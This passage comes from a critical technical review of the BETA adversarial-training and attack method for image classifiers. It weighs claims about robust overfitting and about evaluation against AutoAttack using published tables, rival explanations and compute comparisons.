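Brückner and Scheffer also used a quadratic penalty on the attacker's changes to its data, which gave the attacker a single best reply. Benfield and colleagues dropped the assumption that there is only one. If the attacker has several equally good replies, their classifier is trained against the one that hurts it most. On spam and fake reviews, it predicted later data better than the 2011 model. If the same rule were applied to images, an attacker who cares only about causing mistakes would choose the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy among all those that fool the network. BETA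 instead chooses the one with the largest margin, which may not be the worst for the defender.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, responded to problems with adversarial training without giving the players separate objectives. They kept the zero-sum game and criticised the way people play it. In their model, attacker and defender take turns making the best reply to each other's latest move. This process may never converge, even with a linear classifier and a simple model of robust and fragile features. Yet the game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust.

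The zero-sum game thus has the right answer in their setting, but alternating moves between attacker and defender can fail to reach it. BETA-AT also alternates, and its derivation does not rule out the same failure. With only two classes, changing the loss cannot help, because an exact attacker would make the same moves under either loss.

### What the 2023 paper added

Robey and colleagues started from the classification error and derived, for any number of classes, a game in which the attacker optimizes a margin and the defender minimizes cross-entropy. Proposition 1 justifies the attacker's objective, which earlier methods with mismatched objectives had not done. They turned the derivation into BETA-AT, which, unlike the earlier training methods above, runs a separate search for each wrong class. They also proposed a new hypothesis that the attacker's surrogate loss causes robust overfitting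 and that replacing this loss is enough to eliminate it.

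## Does BETA training remove robust overfitting?

BETA-AT almost entirely removed robust overfitting in Robey and colleagues' experiment. Three existing training methods lost between five and seven points of robust accuracy late in training, while the ten-step version of BETA-AT lost 0.2 points. It is much less clear that the attacker's new objective was the reason. BETA-AT also gives the attacker nine separate searches and far more computation, and other methods have stopped the decline while keeping cross-entropy for the attacker.

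### The decline after the learning rate drops

Long training rarely harms ordinary image classifiers, so practitioners usually train until the loss stops falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed with more than 75 networks that long training does harm adversarially trained classifiers. In their basic CIFAR-10 run, they trained a large network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

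Shortly after the first drop, the network's accuracy on test images under PGD was 56.8 per cent. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6 per cent, although robust accuracy on the training images had kept rising. Accuracy on unperturbed test images rose slightly, from 86.1 to 86.6 per cent, so the decline was specific to robustness.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The smallest drop in robust accuracy was 1.2 points, on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, further training of a published network cut its robust accuracy from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent at a budget of 4/255. TRADES and single-step training also overfitted. Wider networks were more robust overall, but their robust accuracy still fell as training continued.

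The simplest remedy was early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robustness on them during training, and kept the checkpoint that did best. On a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had 53.1 per cent robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3 for the checkpoint that scored highest on the test set itself. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Standard PGD training reached 57.7 per cent at its best checkpoint, against a published 56.6 for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint.

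Other remedies did no better when training ran to the end. Robust accuracy was 51.2 per cent with a patch of each image blanked out and 50.9 per cent with pairs of images blended. Adding unlabelled images clearly improved it, to 59.8 per cent, but only when combined with early stopping.

Reducing the learning rate more slowly and smoothly made the robust test accuracy curves smoother, but they still declined. A few runs avoided the decline, including TRADES on a ResNet-18 with its own 100-epoch schedule, probably because the schedule was short and the network small. With a longer schedule, its accuracy on the same network did decline. Single-step training also showed no decline over 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell, but accuracy declined when training ran for too many epochs. A flat curve in one setting can therefore result from the setting, so it is not enough to show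 that a method removes robust overfitting.

### The experiment of 2023

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an attack step size of 2/255. They plotted learning curves for ten-step PGD training and ten-step BETA-AT, both evaluated against a 20-step PGD attack. The PGD curve rises sharply after the learning rate drops at epoch 100 and then falls, while the BETA-AT curve stays level.

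They also used five attacks to compare each network's best checkpoint on held-out validation images with its last checkpoint. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and superscripts show the number of attack steps. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The final column gives the lowest of the five results, since an attack can only overestimate robustness.

| Training | Clean, best → last | PGD⁴⁰, best → last | BETA¹⁰, best → last | APGD, best → last | Lowest of five, best → last |
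|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD¹⁰ | 83.71 → 83.21 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 | 43.64 → 39.45 |
| TRADES¹⁰ | 81.64 → 81.42 | 47.76 → 42.92 | 44.31 → 40.97 | 43.34 → 41.33 | 43.34 → 40.97 |
| MART¹⁰ | 78.80 → 77.20 | 48.41 → 41.55 | 44.81 → 41.22 | 45.00 → 42.90 | 44.81 → 41.12 |
| BETA-AT⁵ | 87.02 → 86.67 | 43.94 → 42.56 | 42.62 → 42.61 | 41.44 → 41.02 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
| BETA-AT¹⁰ | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
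| BETA-AT²⁰ | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

Under PGD⁴⁰, PGD training loses 6.5 points, TRADES loses 4.8 and MART loses 6.9, while ten-step BETA-AT loses 0.2. Under APGD, the three baselines lose only about 2 points each. In the last column, the baselines lose 2.4 to 4.2 points and BETA-AT loses at most 0.4.

Most of the advantage disappears with early stopping. Ten-step BETA-AT then has 44.3 per cent in the last column, compared with 43.3 to 44.8 for the baselines, though it is more accurate than any of them on clean images. Twenty-step BETA-AT is slightly more robust than the baselines, but each of its nine searches used twice as many attack steps as they did.

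### Problems with the numbers

APGD should be a stronger attack than PGD⁴⁰, yet the last checkpoint of PGD training has 42.62 per cent accuracy under APGD and 39.45 per cent under PGD⁴⁰. On a test set of 10,000 images, APGD therefore missed at least 317 mistakes that PGD⁴⁰ found. The last MART checkpoint shows the same reversal. Overfitting should be visible at these checkpoints, so the small drops in accuracy under APGD probably reflect a weak APGD run rather than an absence of overfitting.

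*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) supports that reading. It tested a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks that includes APGD. The network's robust accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent at the best checkpoint to 42.3 per cent at the end of training. Robey and colleagues used AutoAttack on other people's models but did not test their own trained networks with it.

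Another strange figure is for a network trained on single-step attacks. Its best checkpoint has 94.3 per cent accuracy under a single-step attack and 82.0 per cent on clean images, so the attack appears to raise its accuracy. This can happen when a network has learned to exploit a weak attack, but such networks normally have almost no robustness to PGD, and this one still has 42.6 per cent accuracy under PGD¹⁰. The figure may be a mistake in the table.

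The baselines are also weak compared with published ones. The best checkpoint of PGD training has 46.7 per cent accuracy under PGD¹⁰. Rice and colleagues reported 53.3 per cent with the same budget, number of steps and step size, on a variant of ResNet-18 that applies normalisation and activation in a different order. Wang and colleagues got 52.5 per cent with that variant under PGD²⁰. Both figures are higher than anything BETA-AT reached under PGD, even with 20 steps.

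This doesn't make the comparison between methods unfair, since the same settings may have hurt all the networks, but it leaves open whether BETA-AT's robustness would hold steady in a well-tuned run. The training also seems to have differed from the usual kind, because clean accuracy falls in every row of the table above, whereas in both other groups' CIFAR-10 runs with PGD it rose as robustness fell.

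Robey and colleagues gave no error bars. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images alone gives a standard error of about half a point for an accuracy near 45 per cent, and differences between training runs add to this. A drop of six points is too large to dismiss as noise, but the early-stopped methods are too close together to rank from single runs, and the difference between losing 0.2 and 0.5 points means little.

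### The price of a steady curve

Robey and colleagues plot seconds per epoch against accuracy under PGD²⁰ for BETA-AT, PGD and TRADES with 5, 10 and 20 steps. BETA-AT takes considerably longer and tends to be more robust, especially at the last checkpoint.

The plot still doesn't compare methods at equal computation. The BETA-AT run with the fewest steps, five, needs 46 gradients per image for each update, counting the one for the weights, while the PGD run with the most steps, 20, needs 21. A fair comparison would need a PGD run with about 45 steps.

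Early stopping adds much less computation than BETA training. Testing 1,000 held-out images with ten-step PGD after every epoch takes about 10,000 gradients, roughly 2 per cent of the 539,000 or so needed to train on the other 49,000 images. Training can also end soon after the first drop in the learning rate. Ten-step BETA-AT needs more than eight times as many gradients as PGD training to reach similar robustness.

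In the draft replies to reviewers, *A message to the AC*, Robey and colleagues argue that a good last checkpoint matters when no validation set is available, and that theirs is "the first algorithm to provide this". The first point has limited force, because anyone with a training set can hold out a small part of it for validation. The second is wrong, because earlier methods had already nearly eliminated the decline.

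One of these came from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. It combines softer training labels, taken from another network's predictions, with an average of the weights from different points in training. Another, adversarial weight perturbation, also dates from 2020 and trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. Wang and colleagues tested both methods alongside their own, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 variant:

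| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| TRADES | 48.09% | 46.40% |
| Softer labels and averaged weights | 49.82% | 49.37% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |

These methods raise the peak as well as removing most of the decline. BETA-AT does little for the peak unless it uses 20 steps.

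### One data set and one architecture

A reviewer was not convinced that results from a single data set and architecture could show that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, and suggested also testing on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Reviewers also asked for tests with larger networks.

*A message to the AC* replies that testing only on data sets up to the size of CIFAR-10 is standard practice, and cites the papers that introduced PGD training and MART. It responds to the request for larger networks by asking, "Is there a reason to believe the results won't hold for larger models?" It also defends the lack of error bars by citing precedent. The drafts also stress that the elimination of robust overfitting is an empirical finding, since the phenomenon is defined empirically.

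Precedent is a fair defence for a paper that introduces a training method, but Robey and colleagues also claim that robust overfitting is an artefact of improper surrogates and that a correct formulation "is enough to solve it". Rice and colleagues showed that robust overfitting occurs on four data sets and several architectures, so a claim to have eliminated it needs similarly broad evidence.

Results may also differ on larger networks and other datasets. Larger networks can memorise more, and in Wang and colleagues' tests PGD training lost 6.1 points under AutoAttack on a larger network, compared with 5.2 on the smaller one. Rice and colleagues found the worst overfitting on ImageNet, where BETA-AT would need a search for each of 999 wrong classes.

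### What does the network memorise?

Most rival explanations start from the observation that, late in training, the network learns something from the perturbed training images that does not carry over to new images. They differ over what it learns.

Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to an imbalance between the two players, the network and the attacker. They distinguish robust features, which remain useful under any allowed perturbation, from non-robust features, which help to classify clean images but which an attacker can reverse. For example, an attack on a picture of a cat might add a faint pattern typical of dogs. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit such patterns image by image. When the learning rate drops, smaller updates let it fit finer boundaries and memorise that this picture is a cat despite the dog pattern. The network then treats the pattern partly as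 evidence for "cat", so an attacker can make it misclassify a test picture of a dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern that the dog already has.

This account makes unusual predictions, and several of them held up:

- Without a drop in the learning rate, robustness did not decline before the end of training. Whenever the drop came, the decline followed at once, and larger drops made it worse.
- Wang and colleagues saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60. After the drop, later checkpoints classified most of them correctly. Without the drop, they got fewer than 25 per cent right.
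- If training cats often passed for dogs before the drop, test dogs passed for cats more often afterwards. The correlation was close to zero when the learning rate stayed the same.

Robust overfitting does not require a drop in the learning rate, because the SVHN networks that Rice and colleagues trained began to overfit before the drop. But their training started at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which fits the idea that small updates make memorisation possible.

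A second explanation is that standard labels act like noise. They put all the probability on one class, even when a perturbation has made the image ambiguous, so a network has to memorise individual images to fit them perfectly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a network can reach almost 100 per cent robust accuracy on its training images while doing much worse on test images.

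Wang and colleagues object that label memorisation can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. The objection is weaker if the perturbations cause the label noise, because ordinary training has no perturbations. Softer labels do help. In Wang and colleagues' test of a method that builds labels from the network's own earlier predictions, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 50.1 to 49.1 per cent.

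Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the memorisation to particular images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each. At their most robust checkpoints, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. For a much larger architecture the number was 1,559, so whether an image is "unlearnable" in this sense depends on what the network can represent. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 per cent of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones, overfitting worsened.

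They also tested distillation as a remedy, training a network on a robust teacher's predicted probabilities. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.5 points when it was uncertain about them. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was also higher with the uncertain teacher, at 50.6 per cent compared with 40.7.

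A fourth explanation is that the network comes to rely less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*). Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the logit for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. The network then has less other evidence to use when an attacker damages those features.

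Wei and colleagues measured how similar the evidence for different classes was inside the network. The similarity score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9, 47.8 and 42.5 per cent. With a method that uses softer labels, both the score and robust accuracy stayed high. This is a correlation, and the loss of shared features could be a side effect of memorisation. The two explanations are compatible, and Wei and colleagues think that memorisation contributes.

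### Does the surrogate explanation fit?

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the zero-sum surrogate game's lack of guarantees. Their explanation has no obvious link to the learning rate. The attacker maximises cross-entropy on both training and test images, before and after epoch 100, so the choice of loss alone can't explain why robustness peaks and then declines only on the test images.

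The timing of robust overfitting may even count against the idea that a mismatch between cross-entropy and margin attacks causes it. The two attacks tend to agree more as the logits grow, and networks usually become more confident about their training images late in training. The attacks should therefore become more alike just when overfitting sets in.

Training on cross-entropy attacks does not always lead to robust overfitting. ReBAT, a method from Wang and colleagues, generates its training perturbations with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. It changes the defender's training instead, keeping the model's predictions close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its past weights, and lowering the learning rate less sharply. In their tests, ReBAT's robustness held steady on CIFAR-10 and fell by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

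Lee and Chung's theory raises a more basic difficulty, because BETA-AT would overfit in the setting they analyse just as standard adversarial training does. They prove that a small two-layer network trained adversarially learns the useful feature, then memorises noise if the training set contains a few unlearnable examples. Its robust error on new data ends up at about one half or higher, but goes to zero without those examples. The setting has two classes and the attacker maximises the logistic loss, so a margin attacker like BETA-AT's would choose the same perturbations.

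The model is artificial, because it prevents the network from representing one of the features and restricts the training attack to one part of the input. But it proves that robust overfitting can occur without any mismatch between cross-entropy and the margin. The three-class model that Wei and colleagues analyse supports the same conclusion. Both players use the largest negative margin as the loss, yet above a certain budget training still discards the shared features, even though keeping them would make the classifier more robust.

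BETA-AT could still reduce overfitting in real networks. A method can reduce overfitting without removing its original cause, as early stopping does.

### Would a stronger attacker be enough?

BETA-AT makes three changes to the attack at once. It replaces the attacker's surrogate with a margin loss, searches separately for each wrong class, and computes nine times as many gradients. *A message to the AC* treats the first as the only change when it argues that the surrogate must be the flaw that leads to overfitting.

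A stronger attacker can reduce overfitting without a change of loss. Wang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and the usual budget of 8/255 until the learning rate dropped, then kept the same loss but raised the budget to 10, 12 or 16/255 and added more attack steps. Overfitting shrank, and with 12/255 the averaged network had more than 57 per cent accuracy under PGD²⁰, though 16/255 hurt robustness. If BETA is simply better at finding mistakes, it might restore the balance between the players in a similar way.

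That comparison has limits, because a larger budget permits perturbations that BETA can't use. Stronger attacks also tend to reduce clean accuracy, but ten-step BETA-AT had higher clean accuracy than PGD training (85.4 per cent compared with 83.7), which suggests that BETA may act as a weaker attack. The margin attacker's best perturbation never has a higher cross-entropy than the cross-entropy attacker's, so BETA may raise the defender's loss less. Weak attacks also cause little overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that overfitting grew with the training budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. The 20-step results fit this explanation less well, because clean accuracy was lower there and robustness was higher.

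Training with several attacks that each use 90 gradients per image would distinguish between these possibilities. All the runs below would use the same budget and learning-rate schedule.

| Training attack | Searches × steps | If this also prevents the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one long search | 1 × 90 | More steps are enough |
| Cross-entropy, random starts | 9 × 10 | Repeated searching is enough |
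| Largest margin, random starts | 9 × 10 | The margin loss works without separate targets |
| Cross-entropy towards each wrong class, keeping the perturbation with the highest loss on the true label | 9 × 10 | Separate targets work without the margin loss |
| BETA | 9 × 10 | (the method under test) |

The strongest evidence for the surrogate explanation would be if both margin attacks prevented the decline and none of the cross-entropy attacks did. Each run would need several random seeds and an AutoAttack test at both checkpoints. Comparing networks with equal robust accuracy on the training images would also help, because a method that just learns more slowly will look stable if training ends too soon.

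A test that takes less compute would use only two CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, where there is no mismatch between the margin and cross-entropy attackers. If robustness still peaks and then declines, something other than that mismatch must be the cause, at least with two classes.

Robey's doctoral thesis repeats the claim that the non-zero-sum formulation eliminates robust overfitting, but later research on robust overfitting has mostly taken other approaches. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists learned smoothing, changes to the adversarial examples used in training, and theories based on stability and training dynamics, but not surrogate losses. Lee and Chung compared 60 networks trained with PGD, TRADES and distillation from four teachers, but none trained with BETA-AT.

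## Does BETA measure robustness more accurately than existing attacks?

BETA gives almost the same estimates of robustness as AutoAttack, the standard test, and takes less time. But BETA's estimate was slightly less accurate on all nine networks that Robey and colleagues compared. Margin attacks find more mistakes than cross-entropy PGD on most networks, but the targeted attack inside AutoAttack already had that advantage.

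### Why a lower figure is a better estimate

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so it may miss one that fools the classifier. The accuracy measured under an attack can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy. It can't be lower as long as the attack uses only allowed perturbations, because any input on which the attack succeeds isn't robust.

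Suppose a classifier is robust on 6,500 of 10,000 images. One attack fools it on 3,400 images and another on 3,460, so the estimates of its robust accuracy are 66.0 and 65.4 per cent. The second is closer to the true 65 per cent. Testers can also count an image as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, which either brings the estimate closer to the true value or leaves it unchanged.

A few networks also have a proven lower bound on their robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The strongest networks have no such proofs, and researchers judge attacks on them by which one gives the lowest accuracy.

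### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because many published defences had looked robust only under weak or badly tuned attacks. They fixed all the settings in advance and ran it on 49 networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of the networks, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of those.

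AutoAttack combines four attacks. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the forward and backward passes each attack needs for an image that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Part | What it does | Default settings | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
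| APGD-CE | raises the cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD-T | raises a scaled margin for one wrong class at a time | 9 classes, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 9 classes, 100 steps each | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, using only the network's outputs | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set points, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. Croce and Hein kept a cross-entropy version because it is widely used and did best on randomised defences. FAB-T searches differently and can work where gradients are misleading, and Square Attack doesn't need gradients.

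The objective in APGD-T is a version of the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR. Without a target class it is

DLR = (max over j ≠ y of f_j − f_y) / (f_(1) − f_(3))

where f_(1) and f_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the largest negative margin. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the margin is −1 and the DLR is −0.53. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the margin to −10 but leaves the DLR at −0.53. Croce and Hein wanted this property because extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of a plain margin, as it does with cross-entropy. The denominator also discourages the attack from raising a third class along with the leading wrong one, whereas cross-entropy rewards that.

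In the targeted DLR for class t, the numerator is M_t, the same negative margin that BETA maximises, and the denominator becomes f_(1) minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. The denominator is positive unless the top four logits tie, so the targeted DLR is positive exactly when M_t is. If APGD-T could find exact maxima for every wrong class, it would find a mistake whenever one exists, which is the guarantee that Proposition 1 gives BETA. On CIFAR-10, APGD-T's nine targets cover every wrong class. In theory, there is reason to prefer both attacks to maximising cross-entropy, but no reason to prefer BETA to APGD-T.

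RobustBench ranks networks by their "best known" robust accuracy. This is usually the AutoAttack result, but a lower figure from another attack can replace it. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the leaderboard the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

### Nine networks from the leaderboard

Robey and colleagues ran BETA with the RMSprop optimiser on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. BETA and APGD-T each used 30 steps and one restart, and AutoAttack used its default settings. The table gives Robey and colleagues' results in per cent, with clean accuracy and the current best-known figures from RobustBench. The numbers after "WideResNet" describe the network's size.

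| Network | Clean | BETA | APGD-T | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.78 | 70.75 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.37 | 67.33 | 67.31 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.75 | 66.71 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.27 | 66.26 | 66.11 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-A4 | 91.58 | 65.88 | 65.88 | 65.79 | 65.79 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50 | 64.73 | 64.71 | 64.64 | 64.58 |
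| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54 | 64.36 | 64.27 | 64.25 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.58 | 63.45 | 63.44 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 89.01 | 63.38 | 63.37 | 63.35 | 63.35 |

BETA's robust accuracy estimates are 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, so it found 3 to 17 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Its estimates matched APGD-T's on one network and were 0.01 to 0.13 points higher on the other eight. Different random starting points could change gaps this small, but all eight are unlikely to go the same way by chance.

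Robey and colleagues write in their abstract that their framework "matches and in some cases outperforms state-of-the-art attacks". The claim that it matches them is fair if a tenth of a point doesn't matter, but none of the nine comparisons supports the claim that it outperforms them.

The ResNet-18 networks trained for the paper offer slightly more support for BETA. Ten-step BETA gave a lower accuracy than APGD at 6 of the 14 checkpoints, but those APGD runs seem weak compared with PGD⁴⁰. APGD gave the lower accuracy at all six BETA-AT checkpoints, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, perhaps because training had made those networks resistant to BETA in particular.

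On five of the nine leaderboard networks, the best available figure comes from combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a 2019 attack with the same objective as BETA. Attacks with this margin objective can apparently still find a few mistakes that AutoAttack misses, so BETA's small deficit is more likely to come from its short search than from its objective.

Robey and colleagues suggest a different reason, that AutoAttack runs for 100 iterations with five restarts, giving it "an unfair computational advantage". But Croce and Hein specify an ensemble in which APGD-CE has no restarts, Square Attack runs once, and the two targeted attacks run once per target class. The error may come from the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper, which mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack. Robey's thesis repeats the error. AutoAttack does use far more computation than BETA, but APGD-T had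 the same number of steps and restarts as BETA and still did at least as well.

### How much faster is it?

In an appendix, Robey and colleagues report that BETA was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on these networks. As in the accuracy comparison, BETA ran for 30 steps per class, while AutoAttack's gradient-based parts ran for 100. If BETA's running time is proportional to the number of steps, a 100-step version would be only about 1.5 times faster than AutoAttack.

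Judging by the number of passes, BETA's advantage could have been larger. Its nine searches of 30 steps need 540 passes, while AutoAttack needs 9,727 on an image that survives all its attacks, about 18 times as many. AutoAttack saves some of that work because, as *Less is more* notes, it runs its attacks one after another and skips images that an earlier attack has already broken. But about two thirds of the images survived in these tests, so this saving explains only part of the difference between that ratio and the measured advantage.

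Robey and colleagues also wrote in *A message to the AC*, their draft replies to reviewers, that BETA was more than 4.5 times faster than APGD-T. They didn't give the number of steps, and the published paper omits this comparison. The two attacks need the same number of gradients when they use the same number of steps and target classes, so a gap that large almost certainly comes from unequal settings or inefficient code. Running APGD-T for 100 steps and BETA for 30 would account for a factor of 3.3.

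The two speed-ups are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that APGD-T takes nearly 90 per cent as long as the whole of AutoAttack, yet by Melamed and colleagues' count it accounts for less than a fifth of AutoAttack's passes. Running APGD-T with extra restarts would explain the timings, but then they would not show that BETA is the more efficient algorithm.

### Better than cross-entropy, or better than other margin attacks?

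The leaderboard comparison doesn't include a PGD attack on cross-entropy by itself, so it can't show that such attacks overestimate robustness, though Robey and colleagues cite it as evidence of this in their replies. Other researchers have tested the claim directly.

Croce and Hein ran APGD with three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 per cent with the plain margin and 48.5 per cent with the DLR. These averages exaggerate the difference for ordinary adversarially trained networks, because some of the 43 defences make cross-entropy gradients almost useless. One such defence had 89.5 per cent accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.0 per cent under APGD-T.

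*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 29 leaderboard networks, including six of the nine in the table above. With 100 APGD steps and a single search, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy on those six by 0.8 to 2.1 points, or about 1.6 on average. BETA's figures are lower by a further 0.8 to 1.4 points, or about 0.9 on average, because of its separate searches, different optimiser and use of 270 gradients instead of 100.

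Changing the loss doesn't always help, though. On the network from Mądry's group, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 44.8 per cent under APGD-CE and 46.0 per cent with the untargeted DLR, even with five restarts. With nine separate targets, accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent. On a network from Rice and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 57.0, 55.7 and 53.4 per cent, so both changing the loss and using separate targets helped.

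This evidence supports Limitation I's practical warning that cross-entropy PGD often overestimates robustness by a point or two, and occasionally by far more. It doesn't support replacing APGD-T with BETA, because APGD-T already combines a margin-like loss with separate targets and has been part of AutoAttack since 2020.

### The margin isn't always the best objective

Xie and colleagues proposed a third objective, the probability margin, which is the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the correct class. The 2020 attack GAMA uses the same difference along with a λ term. The probability margin's gradient depends on all the classes, unlike the plain margin's, because every logit affects the probabilities. Xie and colleagues showed that this gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the probability of the correct class and one that raises the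 probability of the leading wrong class.

The table shows some of their results with a single 100-step APGD search, and the last column gives their AutoAttack figures. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (93.25% clean) | 73.45 | 71.54 | 71.39 | 70.70 |
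| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (75.23% clean) | 48.14 | 43.84 | 43.53 | 42.68 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.25 | 59.63 | 57.85 | 57.26 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.15 | 58.59 | 57.19 | 56.42 |

On 6 of the 11 ImageNet networks, the plain margin did slightly worse than cross-entropy. This is the opposite of what Limitation I would lead us to expect, because an exact cross-entropy attack can miss mistakes with larger margins when there are more classes. The likely reason is that, with 1,000 classes, a single margin search pushes towards whichever wrong class currently leads, and that class may never overtake the correct one. The probability margin did better than both on all 11 networks.

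The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) spends its first 25 steps on one of the two probabilities and the other 75 on their difference. Its estimates of robust accuracy are 0.01 to 0.11 points lower than BETA's on five of the six networks that both teams tested, and it uses 100 gradients per image instead of 270. Xie and colleagues report that PMA takes 3 per cent of AutoAttack's running time. When they combined it with a targeted APGD attack, the estimates were 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 networks, in a quarter of the time. BETA's reported speed-up is slightly larger than the combination's, but its estimates are slightly worse.

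AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy are a little too high. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks, robust accuracy on nine of the top ten CIFAR-10 networks fell 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's estimate. On the tenth, a mixture of two networks, it fell 0.99 points below, though RobustBench still lists AutoAttack's 68.06 per cent as that model's best known robust accuracy.

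### Data sets with 100 or 1,000 classes

BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class, so its speed advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 30 steps per class, it needs about 5,900 passes per image on CIFAR-100 and 60,000 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about six times AutoAttack's maximum, because AutoAttack targets only nine classes regardless of how many there are. In their draft replies, Robey and colleagues accept that BETA would have scaling problems with many classes.

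AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues found that this sometimes leaves out the easiest target, and proposed a better selection method, MALT. For each of the 100 leading classes, MALT divides the gap between that class's logit and the correct one by the length of the gap's gradient. A class whose logit is 3 behind but catches up by 6 per unit of perturbation is a better target than one that is 1 behind and catches up by 1, since it needs half the perturbation. For a linear classifier, this rule finds the class an attacker can reach with the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. In one ImageNet example, the successful target had the 52nd-highest logit.

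MALT then runs APGD with the DLR loss on the nine best targets. This takes 1,900 passes, including the choice of targets. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet networks. It found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on eight of them, by 0.01 to 0.07 points, and the same robust accuracy on the ninth. It was about 3.5 times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 5 times faster on ImageNet. Raising the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 made no difference on the one ImageNet network where they tried it.

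RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard now credits MALT with the best-known figures for two networks. Neither this leaderboard nor the CIFAR-10 one credits BETA with any.

### Defences that hide their gradients

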